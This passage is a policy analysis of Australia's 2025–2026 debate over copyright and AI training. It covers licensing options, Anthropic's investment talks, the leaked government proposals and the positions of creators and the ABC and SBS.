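The group's main question was whether to create a paid collective licensing scheme for AI or keep relying on voluntary deals. Another was how copyright applies to material people make with AI, including whether anyone owns it. That question also affects the broadcasters as users of AI, since SBS told the Commission it was exploring AI for subtitles and summaries. The group also had to consider a small claims forum for low-value infringements, which the department linked to what AI systems produce. A photographer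 whose picture turned up in a chatbot's answer might find such a forum useful, but it would do little about AI training that takes place in Virginia.

### The licensing options

The department then sent the group a consultation paper, with responses due by 11 December. Going by a summary from Thomsons, another law firm, the paper's three licensing options would give copyright owners very different amounts of control.

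Option A was to keep voluntary licensing. A company that wants to use SBS's archive must reach a deal with SBS or with a collecting society that SBS has authorised. Copyright owners keep the right to refuse, but small owners may get no offers because negotiating with them costs too much.

Option B was a compulsory statutory licence. Parliament would permit the use, developers would pay a fee, and no owner within the scheme could refuse. Australia already has licences like this for copying by schools and governments. If the parties cannot agree on a fee, the Copyright Tribunal can set one. A developer may be able to start before the fee is settled if it promises in writing to pay. Copyright Agency, the collecting society for writers and publishers, explains in its *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025) that commercial agreements now cover most uses under the existing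 licences, and that both sides negotiate these agreements knowing that the Tribunal can step in.

Option C was extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society could license a whole class of works, including those of owners who had never joined it. Any owner could withdraw and negotiate alone. A developer would get most of the class in one deal, though the licence would be worth less if the best-known owners withdrew.

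| Rule | Can an owner prevent the use? | Does the owner get paid? | Position after 26 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and data mining exception | Only if the use is unfair | No | Ruled out |
| Option A: voluntary licence | Yes, by refusing a deal | Yes, if the deal includes a fee | Current law, under review |
| Option B: statutory licence | No | Yes | Under consideration |
| Option C: extended collective licence | Yes, by withdrawing | Yes | Under consideration |

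Rowland ruled out an exception that allowed free use without permission. Paid use without permission was still possible, as in Option B, which would let a company train on SBS's archive over SBS's objection, and Option C, which would let it train unless SBS withdrew. On the ordinary reading, the decision also excluded a free opt-out rule, because the European Union's version is itself a text and data mining exception. Rowland's broader assurance about not weakening copyright is harder to apply, since an owner who loses the right to refuse could reasonably call Option B a weakening even if paid. This ambiguity was behind the accusations of a reversal over two confidential government proposals in September 2026.

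Screenrights, the collecting society for film and television makers, chose Option C. Its *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) reported that 64.2% of members who answered its survey were willing to license to AI developers or not opposed to doing so. Of these, 82.3% could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could. Screenrights could end up running such a scheme, so it has an interest in the result, but the survey does point to a weakness in Option A. Screenrights opposed Option B because some members want no part in AI training, while others want to control what the AI produces. It also feared that a compulsory licence would override the wishes of Indigenous communities about the use of their traditional knowledge.

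### The Commission's advice to wait

The Commission dated its final report 10 December and released it on 19 December, according to Simpsons' *Update Productivity Commission recommends Australian Government wait and monitor the interaction*. It now considered any change to copyright law premature. It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring the market for licensing open web material, the royalty incomes of creators and the limits that overseas courts set on exceptions such as fair use. If these issues remained unresolved after three years, the government could set up an independent review.

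This reasoning depended heavily on how American courts would rule. If they require licences for most training, the Productivity Commission argued, companies will have to pay in the United States too, and Australia will no longer be at a disadvantage even if it leaves its law unchanged. If they allow most training for free, an Australian licensing scheme may attract little investment, because companies can still train elsewhere at no charge. The Commission also worried that an exception would be hard to undo, since Parliament could repeal it but could not reverse the training already done under it. The rapper Adam Briggs had made much the same point to a parliamentary inquiry in September, saying it would be "hard to get the genie back in the bottle" (Region, 2025).

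The Commission found problems with each of the narrower designs it considered. The European opt-out had no standard form, which left owners unsure whether they had opted out effectively and developers unsure which works they could use. Extended collective licensing would need a similar mechanism, and records for up to hundreds of millions of websites. An exception for the open web alone would cover valuable work that also appears elsewhere, such as newspaper articles.

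That last problem particularly affects the ABC and SBS, which publish their news online without a paywall. The Commission observed that AI companies tend to seek deals when an owner has blocked access or when they want to reproduce the owner's text word for word. The broadcasters therefore have less to sell under voluntary licensing than a newspaper that charges subscribers, even though the law protects both equally.

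Waiting is easy for the government but can hurt some copyright owners. Developers can keep training overseas during those three years, and small owners who would accept a modest fee may get nothing. The Commission said an exception might be appropriate later if creators' incomes kept growing and the uncertainty over AI training cleared. It also said the government could consider statutory or collective licensing if unpaid training significantly reduced those incomes.

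By April 2026, the government had accepted neither the three-year wait nor a licensing scheme. It said in its response to the earlier Senate inquiry that it was still considering the reference group's feedback and might later consult on other copyright and AI issues (Copyright Agency, *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry*, 2026).

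## Anthropic's investment plans and the copyright question, February to July 2026

While the Attorney-General's Department worked through the reference group's answers on licensing, other parts of the government were trying to attract investment from Anthropic. The company was looking for places to add computing capacity, and ministers wanted data centres that would create jobs and pay for their own power. By July, newspapers were reporting that a multibillion-dollar investment depended on copyright. Official documents released under freedom of information law support part of this account, but some of the largest figures come from a tip-off or newspaper reports.

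### From New Delhi to Canberra

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at an AI summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Charlton's briefing notes, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), listed major investment first among Australia's aims. Officials also wanted Charlton to find out how Australian copyright law affected Anthropic's business and ask about alternatives "outside the Copyright Act". The government had rejected a text and data mining exception four months earlier, so officials may have been looking for a way to satisfy the company without amending the Act. The department blacked out the part of the notes about what Anthropic wanted.

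Anthropic was already planning a visit to Canberra. On 12 February it offered to bring experts on several subjects, including copyright, according to emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released. On 4 March it asked for a call about "other issues related to model training", and an adviser to the industry minister, Tim Ayres, suggested using part of a meeting on 12 March for this. The March emails don't mention copyright, though it was the obvious training issue to raise.

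On 17 March Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, asked for a meeting between Amodei and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. His email mentioned safety, national security and computing capacity, but not copyright. But Treasury's briefing note for the meeting recorded that Amodei wanted to discuss barriers to AI training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). Anthropic may have raised the subject in another conversation.

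The same note provides the best evidence that Anthropic linked investment to copyright. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026), which relays a report in the Australian Financial Review (AFR), quotes Treasury as writing that investment in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic wanted certainty about its liability to copyright owners. According to the note, it did not ask for an outright exemption, but it raised the "long tail" of small owners who are hard to find and license individually. Treasury wrote this before the meeting as a forecast of what Amodei would say, so it is not a record of what he said or of any offer.

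Australasian Lawyer puts the proposed investment at US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion). The passages it quotes from the note do not give an amount, so it is unclear whether the figure came from Treasury or from the newspaper's other reporting.

Treasury was sceptical of Anthropic's case. In the brief that Treasury (2026) later released, officials told Chalmers to encourage the company to keep negotiating licences with large copyright owners under the existing law. They noted that Anthropic had made no submission to the Attorney-General's Department, which had received 57 from others. The department had aimed its consultation at members of the reference group, which did not include Anthropic. Still, the company had taken its concerns to ministers who wanted investment rather than to the department in charge of copyright.

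Amodei met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton on 1 April, and the government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding. The text released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) covers AI safety, economic research, energy and skills. It has no legal effect, commits neither side to spend a particular sum and does not mention copyright, although Anthropic promises to uphold Australia's laws. The $555bn in Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal* appears to be the value of Anthropic itself, not of the agreement.

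The AFR reported that Anthropic had privately discussed copyright with the data centre operators NEXTDC, AirTrunk and Canberra Data Centres, according to W.Media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*. A copyright rule that brought AI training to Australia would bring these companies customers.

### Why train models in Australia

AI companies need data centres to train and run models. Running a model in Australia shortens the wait for users there and lets businesses keep sensitive data in the country. When Anthropic announced its Sydney office in March, it said Australian customers often asked for local capacity, and that it was exploring how to provide this through partners' existing data centres. It said its talks about longer-term infrastructure were at an early stage.

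Training can happen almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity, because no user is waiting for a reply. In its brief for the 1 April meeting, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources attributed Anthropic's interest to the prospect of cheap renewable energy. The AFR also mentioned Australia's political stability and close ties to the United States. Until that meeting, Anthropic had built its own data centres only in the United States, where opposition to them may be another reason for its interest in Australia. In Lovelace's *Creators call on Australian govt to hold firm on AI copyright* (2026), Nicholas Pickard of the music collecting society APRA AMCOS said communities across the United States were fighting new data centres before the midterm elections.

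Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group that campaigns on AI safety, argues that Australia should want to host AI training too. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), he compares training to a fuel refinery and running models to a petrol station. He argues that a country that hosts training would have more influence over AI companies and more secure access to their best models. This may be too optimistic, because a foreign company would still own the model and could move a copy elsewhere in minutes.

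Australian copyright law applies to training a model in Queensland, even if the company first collected the text in Virginia, because the chips need a copy of the text nearby. Running a finished model there doesn't require that copy.

The company must also commit to most of the cost of a data centre before it trains anything. If a court later found that the training infringed copyright, the company could owe damages on many works and might have to stop using the site for training. Anthropic's American settlement over pirated books came to roughly US$3,000 for each of about 500,000 titles. At that rate, claims over five million works would cost US$15 billion, as much as the entire reported Australian investment. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the risk, because the settlement concerned pirated copies and American law allows large fixed damages that Australian law does not.

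Licences reduce this risk but can't remove it. Sadler points out that a company could sign every licence on offer in Australia and still face claims from owners it couldn't identify, many of them overseas. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council, said in June that a company would need a deal with every recording artist on earth. ARIA (2026), the record labels' association, called this nonsense. Farquhar's example was poor because record labels and collecting societies can license very large catalogues at once. The many websites with no known owner are a better example.

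Australian law is already fairly clear that training requires a licence, so "certainty" is a slightly misleading word for what Anthropic lacks. The company wants a practical way to comply, or a limit on what it would owe if it could not. The United States does not offer full certainty either. Treasury counted 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright as of February 2026, and noted that the White House wanted the courts to decide whether training is fair use. AI companies still build there, where they have won some early rulings and a large industry already exists.

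According to the AFR, technology companies were privately warning in March that the chance to attract this investment could pass within 18 months. Britain had just moved away from its previously preferred policy, an exception with an opt-out. Sadler named Canada and Japan as rivals. Ministers could not easily test such warnings, because only the companies know what they would do if Australia refused. Some investment continued without a change in the law. In September, The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) reported that Anthropic had signed a deal in Australia. However, a deal for data centres does not show that a company will train models in them.

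### The joint statement and the creators' fund

Charlton had said in March that copyright law was "not working" in the age of AI. In mid-May, reports that the government was willing to reopen the law in its talks with AI companies alarmed the media and creative industries. Eighteen organisations published a joint statement on 22 May. It appears in NAVA's *Australian creator groups send clear message to Government*. NAVA represents visual artists, and the other signatories included the ABC, SBS, Nine, News Corp's Australian arm, the Copyright Agency and several music bodies.

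In the statement, the organisations told the government to "hold the line" on its October decision and described creative work as "not a bargaining chip in a trade negotiation". They said they were ready to sign licences, and pointed to deals in music and news as proof that licensing works. Those deals show that AI companies will pay for some large catalogues, but they are weaker evidence that the companies will pay small owners, whom they may have no reason to approach.

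Good Ancestors had already sent Charlton's office a different proposal on 15 May, a draft plan for an Australian AI training scheme, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). A company would pay the government for a permit to train AI in Australia without liability for copyright infringement. The company would have to meet the government's standards for data centres and respect opt-outs by Australian copyright owners. A separate public fund would pay Australian creators. The fund was modelled on the Public Lending Right, under which the government pays authors and publishers for sales lost because libraries lend their books.

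The AFR reported a somewhat different fund, described in Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

| | Fund reported by the AFR | Good Ancestors' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay? | AI companies, through annual payments like a subscription | AI companies would pay a permit fee to the government, which would finance a separate fund |
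| What would companies get? | A text and data mining exemption | Protection from copyright claims over training in Australia |
| Could owners refuse? | Not reported | Australian owners could opt out |
| How much would creators get? | Not reported | Left open |

Good Ancestors wanted to keep the permit fee and the fund apart partly to avoid constitutional problems. Its email did not specify the problems, but a likely precedent is a 1993 High Court decision that struck down a levy on blank cassettes, which Parliament had created to compensate copyright owners for home taping. The court held that the levy was a tax, and the Constitution does not let Parliament combine a tax with other matters in the same law.

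The best-known figures came from David Pocock, an independent senator whose office received a tip-off in late June about an industry proposal. Under the proposal, companies would invest at least A$50 billion in data centres and pay a reported A$350 million a year into a creators' fund in return for a copyright carve-out. Pocock told the Senate on 1 July that cabinet was considering "the ultimate dirty deal". The government called these claims inaccurate and repeated that it had no plans to weaken copyright.

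According to Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws*, the AFR then reported that Anthropic was pushing for a deal along the lines Pocock had described. Unnamed government and industry sources told the Guardian they doubted there was any such deal with Anthropic or other companies. The Guardian also reported that ministers were split. Ayres and Charlton were keenest on investment, while Attorney-General Michelle Rowland and Arts Minister Tony Burke wanted to protect creators. In the released emails, the detailed scheme comes from Good Ancestors, not Anthropic. No public document confirms that Anthropic offered A$50 billion or agreed to pay into a fund.

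The reported A$350 million would be about 0.5 per cent of the A$68 billion that the joint statement gives as the size of the creative industries. It would be only somewhat more than the A$200 million to A$250 million a year that the government expected platforms' deals with news businesses alone to provide.

Many creators objected to a fund of any size. "We don't want patrons," the author Anna Funder said at Parliament House, as quoted by Lovelace. In ARIA's *Open letter*, creators complained that a technology company could shut a fund down when it stopped being useful. That is a fair criticism of voluntary payments, but less so of a public fund. An objection from Josephine Johnston, the chief executive of the Copyright Agency, applies to both. She said creators would depend on the generosity of technology companies and the priorities of future governments. An owner with a legal right to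 refuse would not depend on either.

On 14 July the ABC joined Australian and international copyright owners in a letter to Albanese. IMPF, which represents independent music publishers, published it as *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026). The signatories called the permit and fund an exception "by another name". They argued that it would excuse past infringement, undercut companies that had paid for licences and put an arbitrary price on very different works. They added that some owners would refuse at any price, for instance to prevent misuse of First Nations cultural material.

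They also argued that the scheme would breach copyright treaties, which require a country to treat foreign authors as well as it treats its own. Good Ancestors' plan looks vulnerable on this point because the permit would cover training on works from all over the world, but the scheme as Sadler describes it gives opt-outs and payments only to Australians. The Public Lending Right can favour local authors more easily because the main treaties give authors a right to control copying but no general right to control library lending.

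Sadler replies that creators currently get little or nothing when companies train overseas, so even an imperfect scheme could leave them better off. He also says the permit would not allow companies to break through paywalls, which would leave publishers something to sell. That would help Nine and News Corp more than the ABC and SBS, which publish their news free online.

### The ABC as opponent and possible supplier

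The ABC signed both the May statement and the July letter, but it was open to selling its work. On 21 July its managing director, Hugh Marks, said at a media lecture that the ABC was in commercial negotiations with Anthropic over content for AI training. He said Anthropic was particularly interested in radio and other audio, and also in news and video (How, 2026, *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content*). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was surprised, because "we are not in commercial negotiations with ABC for licensing their content".

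Both accounts could be honest if the two organisations had talked informally and Marks considered that a negotiation. Such talks would be consistent with Treasury's assumption, in its March advice, that Anthropic was already dealing with some large copyright owners. Without a document or a named participant, outsiders cannot tell how far any talks went.

The ABC's two positions are consistent. It objects to a law that would let companies train on its work without its agreement, and such a law would also lower the price it could charge. Even with that exception, companies would need the ABC's help to get the decades of recordings in its archive that a crawler cannot reach.

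### Albanese's speech of 15 July

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said that Australia's artists and journalists should keep ownership and control of what they produce. He promised that the law would make this "plain as day". He said that a company that trains AI on their work must leave the artist in control, including of the price, and that anything less "is theft".

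In the same speech Albanese said the government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment and wanted global firms to develop AI in Australia. He announced an Office of AI in his own department and mandatory national standards for large data centres, with legislation planned for early 2027. He did not say what copyright law would look like and acknowledged that no country had "got this right yet".

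The letter of 14 July had asked for prior authorisation and voluntary licensing. Albanese promised "control", which is less exact. Voluntary licensing clearly gives owners control, while a compulsory statutory licence would be hard to reconcile with the speech. Extended collective licensing falls between the two, because owners could control the price only by withdrawing. Supporters of an opt-out rule could also say it gives owners control, though owners who never objected would have no say over price.

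Albanese also spoke of the artist's control, but copyright often belongs to someone else. The ABC, for example, generally owns the copyright in its employees' reporting, so a right for copyright owners would let it license a journalist's work even if the journalist disagreed. Albanese did not say whether he wanted to change that.

Creative organisations took the Prime Minister's speech as a firm promise. APRA AMCOS (2026) said he had made it clear "that permission and payment must be sought". ARIA (2026) said artists, not the government or a technology company, would decide what their work was worth. The Copyright Agency (2026) saw a commitment to resist AI developers' pressure for harmful changes. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, an academic commentary in Pursuit, treated the matter as settled and said Australia had chosen to require a licence in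 every case.

Lawyers were more cautious, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved. That is the better reading, because the speech changed no law and left the choice between licensing options open. But it did give copyright owners a standard to hold the government to. In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, quoted Albanese's words about theft when it accused the government of reversing its position.

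## The government's two confidential proposals, September 2026

Two months after Albanese promised artists control over how AI companies use their work, a leaked consultation paper showed that his government was considering two ways to let the companies train on works without their owners' permission. David Pocock, the senator who had warned of a "dirty deal" in July, tabled the paper in the Senate on Tuesday 15 September.

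The paper was titled "AI on Australian Terms". Pocock's copy contained screenshots of the proposals, according to *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), an article in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. A wire report in The Queenslander described the paper as a leaked document from the Attorney-General. The ABC reported the next day that senior AI executives were meeting ministers as the leak caused a political row. The ABC had itself taken a side in the dispute by signing the creators' letters of May and July.

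Pocock told the Senate that the government was saying one thing in public and another in consultation. Governments often test options privately before choosing one, and this paper was neither a bill nor a decision. The government had not released any legislative text by 2 November, according to the Digital Creators Coalition.

### Training after enough deals

Under the first proposal, once an AI company had made enough paid agreements with rights holders, it could train on all other Australian material that the owners had not "digitally protected".

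If a company's deals with a record label, two newspaper groups and a book publisher counted as enough, it could copy a food blog written in Hobart and train a model on it without contacting the blogger. To prevent this, she would have to protect the blog before the company's crawler reached it.

Information Age gives no figure for "enough" and does not report who would decide. The AI rule's effect would depend heavily on such details, as with the News Bargaining Incentive. If the rule only counted contracts, a company could sign the cheapest ones. A minimum total payment would prevent that, but the company could still spend all the money on music and news and nothing on photography. Parliament would probably have to set targets for each kind of work and have a regulator or the Copyright Tribunal check that the deals were genuine.

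The threshold would also change what owners could charge. If the law required 20 deals, the company would pay the first 20 owners partly for their own work and partly because their signatures gave it the right to use everyone else's. It would have no reason to pay the 21st owner for anything it could already copy from the open web. The first 20 would probably be large organisations, because a contract with a large owner brings the company more material for the same legal fees.

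It is unclear what a copyright owner without a deal would receive. In Information Age's account, the money comes from the deals, so that owner would apparently get nothing. An October letter to Albanese, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, describes a slightly different bargain. Citing the ABC's report, it says ministers were reportedly considering legal protection for companies that either reached a set number of deals or donated to a funding pool. A pool could pay owners who had no deal, but the signatories expected it to be too small to compensate everyone adequately.

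"Digitally protect" could mean using a paywall, adding a line to robots.txt, attaching a label to a file or listing a work in a public register. If only a paywall or password counted, the ABC would have to restrict access to its website to keep it out of training, even though taxpayers fund the broadcaster to reach everyone. If a line in robots.txt were enough, the ABC could opt out in minutes, but the opt-out would work only if companies obeyed the instruction. Neither measure would remove copies that companies had already collected, or stop a crawler from finding the same article on another site.

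It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover foreign works. Both press accounts refer to Australian material, but a company training a model in Queensland would want text from around the world. If the new permission applied only to Australian works, the company would still infringe copyright in everything else it copied there without a licence. If it covered foreign works too, a novelist in Toronto would have to protect her books because of an Australian law. This may be why the October letter had more than 60 signatories, nearly all from outside Australia.

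### A collective licence that covers non-members

Under the second proposal, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights holder organisations. Each deal would cover the organisation's members and other people in the same industry who had never joined. This is extended collective licensing, which the department had listed as Option C in its 2025 consultation paper.

If a collecting society represents 70% of songwriters, a company that wants to be able to use any song would normally still need to find the other 30%. With an extended licence, the law also applies the terms of the company's agreement with the society to those remaining songwriters.

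The Nordic countries introduced such licences in the early 1960s so that broadcasters could use music and literature without tracing every author. More recently, the National Library of Norway used one for the Bookshelf, an online service that lets people in Norway read twentieth-century books, many of them out of print. Finding every author, translator and illustrator, or their heirs, would have cost far more than most of the books could earn, so the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society for published works. The 2012 version covered books published in Norway up to 2000, including those by authors with no connection to Kopinor. The library pays according to the number of pages it makes available.

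Under Norwegian law, a society can grant such a licence only if it has the government's approval and represents a substantial part of the authors whose works of that kind are used in Norway. The requirement to be representative is the main justification for binding non-members. If most authors have chosen the society to negotiate for them, the price it accepts is probably tolerable to the others too. Non-members have the same right as members to a share of the money. An author who objects can have a book removed from the Bookshelf.

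The European Union's 2019 copyright directive sets similar conditions for Denmark, Sweden and Finland. It also requires societies to publicise a licence before the use begins, so that owners can learn of it and withdraw. Countries may use these licences only where getting permission from each owner would be so difficult that a deal is unlikely. Training on millions of works seems to meet that condition.

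The licence is less attractive to owners for AI training than for the Bookshelf. If a Norwegian author withdraws a novel, the library can take it off the website the same day. A company can't do that with a finished model, so a fair Australian scheme would need a notice period before training started. The price is also harder to set, because training has no equivalent of the page counts that Kopinor and the library use.

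The representativeness test would also prevent the licence from covering much of what AI companies want. Australia's established societies cover music, published writing, and film and television. No society represents the people who write product reviews, hobby forums or small business websites, and none could easily claim to. The second proposal would therefore work best for large organised catalogues, which companies can already license in bulk, and would do less about the many unknown owners Anthropic had raised with the government. The first proposal would cover those owners' work, but apparently without paying them.

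Screenrights, the film and television society, had backed this option in 2025, and its explainer *Extended Collective Licensing* calls it a "pragmatic and fair compromise". *On a collision course*, an article from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, describes the right to withdraw as a difficult question and sets out a compulsory licence and a levy on supplying AI models in Australia as alternatives.

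In its letter, the News/Media Alliance objects to a "vague form" of extended licensing and cites a September blog post by the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte, whose title is a question about what the new legislation will look like. The complaint is reasonable, because an extended licence with a strict representativeness test and an easy opt-out is a moderate change to copyright, but without those safeguards it is close to a compulsory licence.

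### A freelance journalist and a broadcaster

Suppose a freelance journalist sells an investigation of a nursing home to a regional news site. Freelancers normally own the copyright in their articles unless a contract transfers it, and she has kept hers. Suppose also that a public broadcaster publishes hundreds of stories a week on its free website and has decades of recordings in its archive.

| | First proposal: enough deals | Second proposal: extended collective licence |
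|---|---|---|
| Does the freelancer get paid? | Apparently only if she has a deal | Yes, if the society can identify and find her |
| How can she refuse? | By digitally protecting the article | By digitally protecting the article |
| Does the broadcaster get paid? | Yes, if it signs a deal | Yes, through a society |
| How can it refuse? | By digitally protecting its site | By digitally protecting its site |
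| What does an owner lose by refusing? | Little, if it had no deal | Its share of the licence fee |

The freelancer doesn't control the website. If protection means a setting on the site, only the publisher can change it, and the publisher may prefer to leave the site open. If another site has republished the article, she needs that site's publisher to change its setting too. A register of individual works would suit her better, though registering every article would take time she could spend on paid work.

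A publisher's deal with an AI company might not help her either. The news site could license her article only if she had given it the right to do so. If she hadn't, the AI company would have to rely on the general permission, and the publisher would owe her nothing for the use unless her contract said otherwise.

Under the second proposal, she would have a claim to payment without negotiating. At present she would have to join a society first. Copyright Agency's *AI and copyright* describes licences it is developing for some uses of AI, which would cover only members who choose to take part. An extended licence would include her unless she opted out, but the society would still have to identify her as the article's author and find out where to send the payment. The amount might be small. If a society collected A$20 million a year and shared it equally among 40,000 writers, each would receive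 A$500. Jennifer Mills, who chairs the Australian Society of Authors, told The Queenslander that writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work, so A$500 would add slightly less than 3%.

The broadcaster is in a much better position because it runs its own website, employs lawyers and is large enough for an AI company to want a contract with it. Under the first proposal, it would do best to protect its site early. If it left the site open until companies had reached the threshold, they could take the articles for free and would need to negotiate only for material that crawlers can't reach. Neither proposal, as reported, would require owners to hand over material, so the broadcaster could still sell access to its archive.

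Under the second proposal, the broadcaster could leave its written news in the collective licence and withdraw its recordings to sell them separately. It would have to check who owned each part of a recording, because a television report can include a composer's music, another agency's pictures and an interview filmed by a freelancer. A five-minute report might need licences from several societies. If the broadcaster withdrew the report, the composer's music might still be available to AI companies through the music society.

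### Is this the exception the government ruled out?

Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's shadow attorney-general, said, "This is a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted ..." and added that the government had ruled out exactly that. The News/Media Alliance letter calls the proposals a broad exception "in all but name".

The charge against the first proposal is largely correct for the Hobart blogger. A company could train on her posts without asking her and apparently without paying her. Rowland objected to this when she rejected a text and data mining exception in October 2025. The proposal is still such an exception even though it lets people refuse, since Europe's exception has an opt-out too. Pursuit likewise described a policy of this kind as a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

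In The Strategist, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors defended his proposed training permit, a conditional scheme, as the opposite of a text and data mining exception, which lets companies train "without obligation". The government could say the same of its first proposal, because companies would have to pay for deals with some copyright owners before they could use other owners' work. This matters to the companies and to the owners who get deals, but a blogger without a deal is no better off because a company has paid a record label.

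The proposal also differs from the exception the Productivity Commission had described, which gave owners no general right to opt out but required each use to be fair. Neither press account of the leaked paper mentions a fairness test, so an owner who failed to protect her work in time might have had a better chance of stopping the company under the exception the government rejected.

Cash's accusation is much weaker against the second proposal. Under an extended licence, companies pay a negotiated price, and non-members share in the payment. The government had also listed this option openly in the consultation paper it issued after ruling out the exception. But the requirement to "digitally protect" a work would make the Australian version harsher than the Norwegian one. A Norwegian author can ask for a book to be removed without having to lock or label every copy.

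In its April response to the Senate inquiry, quoted by the Copyright Agency, the government had said it was "not considering a text and data mining exception". Whether the September paper contradicted this depends partly on what counts as an exception. The first proposal conflicts more clearly with the Prime Minister's speech. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) summarised his July pledge as a plan to stop companies using creative work "without consent, compensation or credit". An owner who never heard about an opt-out hasn't consented, and one who can only stay in or leave does not control the price.

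Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. The paper listed both among its key principles, along with "certainty for all stakeholders, including AI companies". Large owners could have both by opting out and then selling a licence on their own terms. Most small owners would have to choose, because those who opted out would give up the income, as The Queenslander reported, and nobody is likely to approach them for a separate deal.

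The default rule matters because most people do nothing. If negotiating took no time or money, an opt-out rule and a permission-first rule might lead to similar results, since every copyright owner would either make a deal or stay out of the training data. In practice, each owner has to learn about the rule, understand it and act. If only 5% did so, companies could train on the works of the other 95% under an opt-out rule, but on none of them under a permission-first rule. One musician told a Senate committee in 2025 that an opt-out would pit individual artists "against global, billion-dollar companies".

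A permission-first rule also has drawbacks. Many of the 95% might not mind AI training, and some would gladly take a small payment. The rule keeps their work out of models trained in Australia even when nobody objects, while training on the same work may continue overseas. This is the best argument for changing the default, and it favours the second proposal, which would at least pay people who had taken no action.

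The October letter also says the proposals would breach Australia's treaties and leave Australian law out of step with that of the United States, which it says does not allow unrestricted training without negotiation. The claim about the United States is too strong, because American law on this is still unsettled.

### The political reaction and the investment argument

Both the Coalition and the Greens attacked the proposals, and Labor would need one of them, or enough other senators, to pass a bill. Cash wanted the government to enforce the existing law and make AI companies negotiate with every rights holder. That is close to impossible for the open web, so in practice her position would keep most large-scale training out of Australia. Her Liberal colleague James Paterson put more weight on attracting training, warning that Australia had to move quickly on regulation or risk losing the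 national security benefits of hosting training centres.

Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, called the opt-out a "cop out" and accused the government of secretly consulting on how to please big technology companies. She said the companies should ask Australians whether they consented and wanted payment. She objects to allowing use by default, so a simpler opt-out would not address her objection, although an extended licence with generous payments might address part of it.

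OpenAI, by contrast, pressed the government to ease copyright restrictions. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, met officials that week. She told The Australian that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models locally if the talks couldn't get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". Her warning was about training, and copyright had not stopped OpenAI from investing in Australian computing capacity. In 2025, it had signed up to be the first major customer of a new data centre planned by NEXTDC.

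Anthropic's first Australian data centre deal, which became public the same week, fits this pattern. The company will reportedly lease part of a complex that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC wants to build in Queensland's Western Downs, more than 200 kilometres west of Brisbane. Information Age puts the cost of the whole complex at A$32 billion, most of which is not Anthropic's own spending, and notes that the local council had yet to approve it. Anthropic is expected to run Claude there but not to train models unless the law changes. Companies are already willing to pay for capacity to run their models, so the copyright question for the government is how much extra investment training would bring.

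Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music society APRA AMCOS, rejected OpenAI's argument altogether. He accused AI companies of using their size to pressure one government after another into removing an obligation to pay. He said he wanted AI training to happen in Australia under proper licences. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," he said.

APRA AMCOS told the joint committee in its submission that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. If that is true, the companies were calling the licensing system unworkable without having tried it. This weakens their argument most for music, where a company could quickly find out what a licence would cost, and less for the open web.

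Professor Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Australia would gain much by conceding to the AI companies. He told The Queenslander that there was "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting a foreign company train its models in the country. He thought the companies were lobbying in Australia because lobbying there was fairly cheap and other countries might copy its law, and he did not expect them to spend much on training there. If he is right, the government could change its copyright law and get little of the investment it hoped for.

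## What the ABC and SBS asked for, October 2026

The September proposals dealt with copying for AI training. About two weeks after they leaked, the submissions from the ABC and SBS turned attention back to paying for news, including news that a chatbot retells in its own words. Both broadcasters asked Parliament to extend the News Bargaining Incentive to AI companies, but their other complaints differed.

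### The ABC's submission

The ABC wants Parliament to hold AI companies to the same copyright, defamation and privacy rules as media outlets, Stan reported. The ABC called the current system "anti-competitive" and warned that "this unequal treatment will accelerate the cannibalisation of the Australian news industry".

On copyright, the ABC is mainly asking Parliament not to change the law. The Copyright Act already applies to an AI company that copies works in Australia. According to Reuters, the ABC told the committee a few days later that the existing system was adequate.

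Its request has more substance on defamation. If an ABC article falsely calls a builder a fraud, the builder can sue the ABC, but it is less clear whether a company counts as the publisher when its chatbot invents the same accusation. No Australian court has decided the point. The High Court held in 2021 that news outlets publish the comments readers leave on their Facebook pages, but in 2022 it held that Google had not published an article merely by linking to it. A company whose chatbot writes the accusation looks more like a publisher than Google did.

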